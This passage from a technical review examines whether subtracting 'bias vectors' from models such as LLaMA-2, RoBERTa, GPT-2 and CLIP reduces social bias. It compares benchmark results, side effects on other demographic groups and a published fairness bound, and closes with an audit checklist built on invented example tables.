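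As an alternative, they fine-tuned the model on records with little bias and moved the weights further in that direction, again with λ = 0.5. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they attribute to overfitting.

These results are promising but hard to assess. The poster shows the fairness measures in charts, without a table of values, and doesn't include how the researchers picked the biased records or how much the results varied between runs. The procedure is also quite different from the face study's, because the model had already learned the task before the subtraction and wasn't trained afterwards.

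### Why the results look better than on faces

The table compares one result from each experiment, before and after subtraction.

| Study | Model | Material for the component | λ | Bias | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dige and colleagues, preprint | LLaMA-2 7B | Stereotypes and hostile comments | 0.6 | CrowS-Pairs, 0.667 → 0.588 | Commonsense, 59.23% → 57.05% |
| Dige and colleagues, published version | LLaMA-2 7B | Stereotypes and hostile comments | 0.6 | RedditBias t-value, 7.17 → 5.34 | Commonsense, 59.23% → 51.05% |
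| Shirafuji and colleagues | RoBERTa | Stereotypes | 1 | SEAT, 0.733 → 0.570 | GLUE, 0.779 → 0.778 |
| Gao, Niu and colleagues | GPT-2 1.5B | Stereotypes, partly filtered out | 2 | StereoSet gender, 68.70 → 62.62 | Language score, 92.79 → 90.86 |
| Kavuri and colleagues | CLIP, both parts | Stereotypical faces and captions | 0.12 | Gender gap, 0.06 → 0.19 | Accuracy, 0.94 → 0.17 |
| Pote and Pradhan | TabNet | Highly biased records | 0.5 | Four group differences, reported as smaller | Accuracy down 2–3% |

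Apart from CLIP, subtraction reduced measured bias in every one of these, whereas Kamalaruban and colleagues found no clear benefit on faces. The main reason is probably that a bias component is trained on nearly the same thing that the test measures. Take a pair of sentences from CrowS-Pairs and let

m = log p(stereotyped sentence) − log p(other sentence)

The pair counts as biased if m is above zero. Training on stereotyped text tends to raise m. If it raises m from 0.10 to 0.40, then by the first-order argument used earlier, subtraction with λ = 0.6 should lower m to 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.30 = −0.08, and the pair would no longer count as biased. In the face study, the comparable quantity is the difference in age scores between men and women of the same age. Training on gender labels doesn't involve age scores, so there is no particular reason why reversing it should shrink that difference.

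The example also shows how coarse these tests are. A change from 0.10 to −0.08 barely affects what a model writes, but it counts as much as removing a very strong stereotype. A score of 50% can come from a model with no preferences, one with strong preferences that cancel out, or one that no longer understands the sentences. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, argues that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have no right answers for checking a model's competence and no proper way to handle ambiguous cases, so a model can look acceptable on them and still be biased in one direction.

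Success on one type of question may not carry over to another. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), one unlearning method cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% in a question-answering test but by only 6% in a different format. That study didn't test vector subtraction or social bias. In the bias experiments, Dige and colleagues trained partly on StereoSet and tested on CrowS-Pairs, while Gao, Niu and colleagues did the reverse. Both collections consist of short English sentences written to express stereotypes, so training on one and testing on the other is a fairly mild test of whether the effect generalises.

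Stereotype tests also have a neutral value that doesn't depend on facts about the groups, whereas part of the demographic parity difference on face images reflected real differences between the men and women pictured.

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured bias straight after the subtraction. Kamalaruban and colleagues instead measured it after training a new adapter and a new head, which could have undone the edit. A fairer comparison would be to subtract a bias component from RoBERTa, fine-tune the model to predict occupations from biographies, and only then measure the gap between men and women, but none of these researchers did that.

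### Tests on newer models

The models used in the 2024 experiments are now mostly of historical interest. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and BERT and GPT-2 are several years older. Dige and colleagues suggested trying LLaMA-3 and models with more than 7 billion weights, but there seems to be no published test of subtracting a social-bias component from a language model released in 2025 or 2026. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes task arithmetic as underexplored for unlearning in language models generally, and it tests removing knowledge rather than stereotypes.

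The closest thing to a replication is in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It lists results for the Bias Vector method on BERT, where CrowS-Pairs scores fall from 58.01 to 51.74 for gender and from 58.12 to 52.90 for race. This agrees with the original finding on a different measure, but it is unclear whether Lan and colleagues ran the method themselves. Their own method, which trains BERT to make similar predictions whichever group a prompt mentions, scored 50.00 for gender and 47.48 for race.

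Recent work on stereotypes now mostly trains the edit directly. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* trains a LoRA adapter to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their counterparts more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text. On Llama 3 8B, the overall StereoSet bias score fell from 67.69 to 51.71, and the language score fell by only 0.4 points. Gao, Niu and colleagues achieved much smaller reductions with GPT-2, but the comparison favours the newer method. The researchers trained it on one part of StereoSet and tested it on another, and whenever the score for a type of bias dropped below 50 during training, they swapped the two sets of sentences to push it back up. Simply fine-tuning Llama 3 on the anti-stereotyped sentences lowered the score to 55.18. The study compared its method with four others, but not with vector subtraction.

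*WarBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans in Ukrainian and English, doesn't include subtraction either. It trained 48 separate adapters with two direct unlearning methods, and kept all paraphrases of a claim on the same side of the split between training and test data so that a model couldn't do well just by unlearning a reworded test sentence. The same split would be a good way to test whether the effect of subtraction extends to stereotypes that weren't in the component's training material.

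*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone first has to train a model to be biased. This may have discouraged further tests. For a large model, it takes about as much compute as fine-tuning the model to be less biased, which gave better results on LLaMA-2 and CLIP. Training the biased model also produces a file that makes the original model more prejudiced if anyone adds it instead of subtracting it.

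## Effects on other groups and other biases

In the face study, Kamalaruban and colleagues compared only men and women, although UTK-Face also has race labels. Subtracting the gender adapter may have changed how well the model judged the ages of Black or Asian people, but the published figures would not show it. No one appears to have measured such side effects for an attribute component. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of edits, so it is more useful for identifying possible side effects than for estimating how common they are.

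### Why an edit for one attribute affects others

The same weights process every photograph, so changing them can affect everyone. By the first-order formula used earlier, subtracting a component Δθ changes the difference in average age score between any two groups, a and b, by about

−λΔθ · (G_a − G_b)

where G_a is the gradient of the age score, averaged over the photographs of group a. If a and b are racial groups, the change is zero only when the gender component is perpendicular to G_a − G_b, and training on gender labels does nothing to ensure that. Suppose the model uses hair length as a clue to both gender and age, and typical hair length differs between two racial groups. Weakening that feature would then shift the two groups' age scores by different amounts.

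Correlated attributes cause a related problem, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the debiasing paradox. Its example is a salary model in which being a woman and caring for children both lower pay. A correction based only on gender does not help men who care for children, and may leave them further behind.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured this side effect for 11 fairness methods on tables of personal data. Correcting for one attribute made the model less fair on another in 57.5% of cases, not far above the half expected if the effects were random. However, the harm was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases. The share of cases with any harm ranged from 22.5% to 88.3% across methods.

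One of the worst methods changes decisions that the model is unsure about, in favour of the disadvantaged group. When it corrects for sex, many of the uncertain cases are non-white men and white women. It rejects more of the non-white men and approves more of the white women, which widens the gap between races. Side effects this large are avoidable, since *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that five of the methods it tested kept the harm to the other attribute within 5%.

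### Adding a vector for each group

The closest study of task vectors and fairness adds vectors instead of subtracting them. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, split the training data by gender or race and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's examples of the real task. They then added all the resulting task vectors to the original model with one shared scale:

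θ_new = θ0 + λ Σ Δθ_g

where Δθ_g is the vector for group g. They tested this on three kinds of data:

- LLaMA-2 7B detected hate speech in 6,898 short texts, labelled with seven gender groups or eight racial groups.
- Two smaller language models, DistilBERT and Qwen2.5-0.5B, detected toxic comments in a dataset called Civil Comments.
- ViT-Base sorted UTK-Face photographs into people over 30 and people aged 30 or under.

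The study measured accuracy, the demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the true-positive-rate gap and the false-positive-rate gap. The table compares adding the vectors with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, using the midpoints of the reported ranges. The fairness figures are for the worst case among the groups.

| Model and attribute | Accuracy | Parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
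|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, gender | 0.820 → 0.843 | 0.087 → 0.060 | 0.090 → 0.043 |
| LLaMA-2, race | 0.847 → 0.835 | 0.017 → 0.013 | 0.037 → 0.065 |
| DistilBERT, gender | 0.947 → 0.940 | 0.099 → 0.045 | 0.630 → 0.336 |
| DistilBERT, race | 0.947 → 0.936 | 0.099 → 0.058 | 0.306 → 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5, gender | 0.885 → 0.815 | 0.106 → 0.102 | 0.072 → 0.137 |
| ViT-Base, gender | 0.853 → 0.731 | 0.269 → 0.189 | 0.169 → 0.116 |
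| ViT-Base, race | 0.853 → 0.731 | 0.363 → 0.266 | 0.225 → 0.202 |

DistilBERT has the clearest improvement. The ranges for LLaMA-2 overlap heavily. Qwen2.5 lost seven points of accuracy, and its equalised odds difference nearly doubled. The gaps shrank on faces, but accuracy fell by 12 points. The accuracy ranges for the two face models with added vectors are identical to four decimal places, which is odd for models built from different vectors and may be a copying error.

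Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues give more weight to the comparison with LoRA, which reached only about 65% accuracy on faces. This baseline was probably badly trained, since LoRA reached 90% when Kamalaruban and colleagues used it on a very similar age task.

When λ was varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the gender part of the hate speech data, accuracy peaked at about 0.2, where both fairness gaps were relatively large. From 0.3 upwards, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and the gaps gradually shrank. These results are averages over groups. At the scales with the best training accuracy (0.8 for gender and 0.5 for race), fairness improved for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight racial groups.

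In a second experiment, they took the LLaMA-2 model already fine-tuned on everyone and added the vector of a single group, with λ from 0 to 1. They chose the groups with the largest gaps. The results depended heavily on the group:

| Vector added | Average accuracy | Average fairness gaps | Effects on particular groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Slightly higher | Both fell steadily | Women had lower accuracy than other groups and no consistent gain in fairness |
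| Women | Stable | Small, inconsistent improvement | Men's gaps tended to grow, while accuracy rose for trans women |
| Asian | Stable | Both fell | Asian people had the highest accuracy and smallest gaps |
| Native American | Stable | Both grew | Native American accuracy barely changed |

Someone who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong with the Native American vector. The evidence for that group is limited, however, because the dataset has only 153 texts about or from Native Americans, including those used for training. Even if all 153 were in the test set, a rate of 30% would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

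### The bound on disparity and its assumptions

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a limit on the demographic parity difference (DPD) when each group has its own scale λ_g:

DPD(θ_new) ≤ U, where U = 2L Σ |λ_g − 1| · ‖Δθ_g‖

Here ‖Δθ_g‖ is the length of a group's vector, and L limits how much any prediction score can change per unit of distance between two sets of weights. The proof starts from a "balanced" model, θ̄, assumed to have a parity difference of zero. Moving from θ̄ to θ_new changes each score by at most L times the distance between them. Each group's average score can therefore change by at most that amount, and the gap between two groups' averages can grow by at most twice that amount.

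The assumption of zero is hard to defend. They justify it by supposing that the groups' data differ only in the sensitive attribute. If this means that every group has the same distribution of inputs, then any model that sees only the inputs gives all groups the same average score, and there is no disparity to limit. If the inputs do differ, combining the vectors gives no reason to expect a difference of zero. In the invented age example, even a perfect classifier had a difference of 0.20. Without the assumption, the result becomes

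DPD(θ_new) ≤ DPD(θ̄) + U

which allows a large disparity even when every λ_g is 1. Their second bound, for equalised odds, does include the balanced model's own gap. It adds 4√((B₀ + B₁)U) to that gap, where B₀ and B₁ limit how many scores lie close to the decision threshold.

The definition of the balanced model is also inconsistent. The assumption uses the average of the G vectors (λ = 1/G), but the proof uses their sum (λ = 1). With seven gender groups, the average would correspond to λ = 0.14, close to where the gaps were relatively large in the experiment. Another assumption requires the scales to add up to G, so a single shared λ must equal 1, and the theorem doesn't cover the other values in the sweep.

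The theory guarantees only that the upper limit on the bias measures falls as λ approaches 1. For example, the limit could fall from 0.4 to 0.2 while the actual difference rose from 0.05 to 0.15. In slides for the ICLR conference, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the theory guarantees scaling "monotonically controls" the measures themselves.

The bound does not support subtraction. Subtracting a vector at scale λ makes its coefficient −λ, so |λ_g − 1| becomes 1 + λ. At λ = 0.5, the vector contributes 1.5 times as much to the bound as it would if it were left out.

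The experiments don't transfer directly either, because a group's vector, unlike an attribute component, includes the ability to do the main task. Subtracting the Native American vector would remove some of the model's ability to detect hate speech, so one can't conclude that it would reduce disparities. But the mixed results are still a reason for caution about subtraction, because they show that one can't reliably tell from a vector's name which groups it will help.

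### Forgetting one group in CLIP

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, asked what happens to other groups when a model forgets one of them. They used CLIP to sort the 19,962 faces in CelebA's test set into young women, young men, old women and old men, using texts such as "a photo of a young woman". They then tried to make CLIP forget young women in three ways:

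- Prompt erasure replaces the text vector for "young woman" with zeros.
- Prompt reweighting does the same, but first adds part of that vector to the other three, with more going to the most similar ones.
- The refusal vector method finds the direction from the average features of the other groups to those of young women, and deletes it from all image and text features.

None of these subtracts an attribute component or changes CLIP's weights. The classifier also has to identify the group itself, whereas the face study's task was to predict something else.

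The redistribution score is the average size of the change in accuracy across the three groups that CLIP was supposed to keep. The next table gives accuracies in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/32, calculated from the reported changes, averages and gaps between groups.

| Group | Original | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
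| Young men | 92.4 | 93.3 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
| Old women | 25.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 25.9 |
| Old men | 45.4 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 11.0 |
| Redistribution score | – | 24.0 | 37.6 | 21.5 |

Prompt erasure raised accuracy on old women by 71 percentage points, and by 61 and 66 points in two other versions of CLIP. Haruna and colleagues explain that when "young woman" is no longer available, "old woman" is usually the next best match, because the average features of young and old women are more similar (cosine similarity 0.945) than those of young women and young men (0.885).

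The paper describes the change as bias moving to another group, but the redistribution score doesn't distinguish help from harm. CLIP originally misclassified about three-quarters of old women, presumably by labeling most of them young, and removing that label corrected nearly all of these errors. The refusal vector has the best redistribution score in the table even though young men lost 30 points and old men 34. Prompt erasure mainly harms young women, whom CLIP now labels as something else. A table of the wrong labels each group receives would show these effects much better than a single score.

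As with subtraction, applying the refusal vector beyond full strength began to restore the original arrangement of the features. At twice full strength, the edit is a mirror reflection, and applying the same reflection to images and text leaves every similarity between them unchanged.

### Biases that the edit did not target

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) looked for similar side effects in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each of the 160 edits targeted one kind of bias: gender, race, religion or profession. StereoSet was used to measure all four after each edit, giving 640 measurements.

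They used four methods, none of which subtracts a task vector. Two delete a bias direction from the model's internal features, one in a single layer and the other in five. The third adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The fourth, BiasEdit, changes the weights, but it computes the changes with small trained networks.

Their main measure combines StereoSet's language score with its bias score:

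combined score = language score × min(bias score, 100 − bias score) / 50

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. For example, edits aimed at race lowered the combined score by an average of 1.70 for race and 3.20 for profession.

These results could reflect weaker language ability rather than more prejudice. For example, a language score of 90 and a bias score of 60 give a combined score of 72. If an edit lowers those scores to 78 and 55, the combined score falls to 70.2, although the model now prefers stereotypes less often. Language scores fell in seven of the ten models, so general damage to the models probably explains part of the side effects.

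The edits also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the targeted bias score in 72.5% of runs, but the other three methods did so in only 35% to 45%. The study is therefore better evidence about weak edits than about the side effects of successful ones. Religion had the largest side effects in both directions, but StereoSet's religion test here had only 78 examples, so changing one answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

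Debiasing a model for some attributes can also reduce other biases. Lan and colleagues trained their debiasing method only on gender and race, but CrowS-Pairs scores also improved for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. In TinyBERT, though, the overall score fell from 58.16 to 46.22, overshooting the neutral value of 50. Their method does not use subtraction, for which the only evidence is limited. Shirafuji and colleagues subtracted a gender-only bias component, and the effect on average bias across gender, race and religion differed between models.

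### What to measure before accepting an edit

A smaller gap between two groups can hide a loss for people in one of them. In this invented example, an editor subtracts a gender component from an age classifier and checks how many of the people over 40 it finds:

| Group | Really over 40 | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 360 (90%) | 352 (88%) |
| Non-white men | 100 | 85 (85%) | 85 (85%) |
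| White women | 400 | 320 (80%) | 348 (87%) |
| Non-white women | 100 | 75 (75%) | 65 (65%) |
| All men | 500 | 445 (89%) | 437 (87.4%) |
| All women | 500 | 395 (79%) | 413 (82.6%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 850 (85%) |

The gap between men and women falls from 10 points to 4.8, and the model finds more people overall. This would be a success by the face study's measures, but the model now finds 10 fewer non-white women, who were already the worst-served group. The gap between white and non-white people grows from 5 points to 12.5, and the gap between the best- and worst-served of the four groups grows from 15 points to 23.

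An audit that could catch this would compare the edited model with an unedited one, trained in the same way for the real task, on four things:

- Each group and each intersection of groups. The report should give every group's own rates of correct and incorrect positive predictions, with the number of people behind them.
- Attributes that the edit did not target, such as race and age after an edit for gender. In the face study, this would have needed only the race labels already in UTK-Face.
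- The real task. Overall accuracy is not enough when positives are rare, as with baldness.
- An unrelated control task, such as recognising objects, with a new head trained on each version of the model. If the control suffers as much as the real task, the edit has probably caused general damage.

A gap between groups can shrink because one group does better or because the other does worse, so each group's own rates are needed to tell which happened. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks with tabular data and found that gains for disadvantaged groups usually came with losses for advantaged ones. They cite earlier studies of images and text in which fairness methods mostly made the better-served group worse off without helping the others. Whether such losses are acceptable depends on the application.

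One fairness measure can also improve while another gets worse. In the CelebA smile experiment by Aylapuram and colleagues, one method trained a student model to imitate a teacher only on the data to be kept. It reduced the demographic parity difference by 58% but increased the equalised odds difference by 71%. Gradient ascent gave the best result for demographic parity, but it lowered test accuracy from 94.2% to 50.9%, barely better than random guessing between two possible answers.

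For small groups, an audit should count both gains and losses, because the same net change can be strong or weak evidence of a real effect. In the invented example, the net loss of 10 non-white women could come from losing 10 and gaining none, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. It could also come from losing 20 and gaining 10, a drop of less than two standard errors. If an audit tests 20 groups at a 5% significance level, about one would appear to change even if the edit did nothing, so an auditor should confirm any surprising result on new people before accepting or rejecting the edit.
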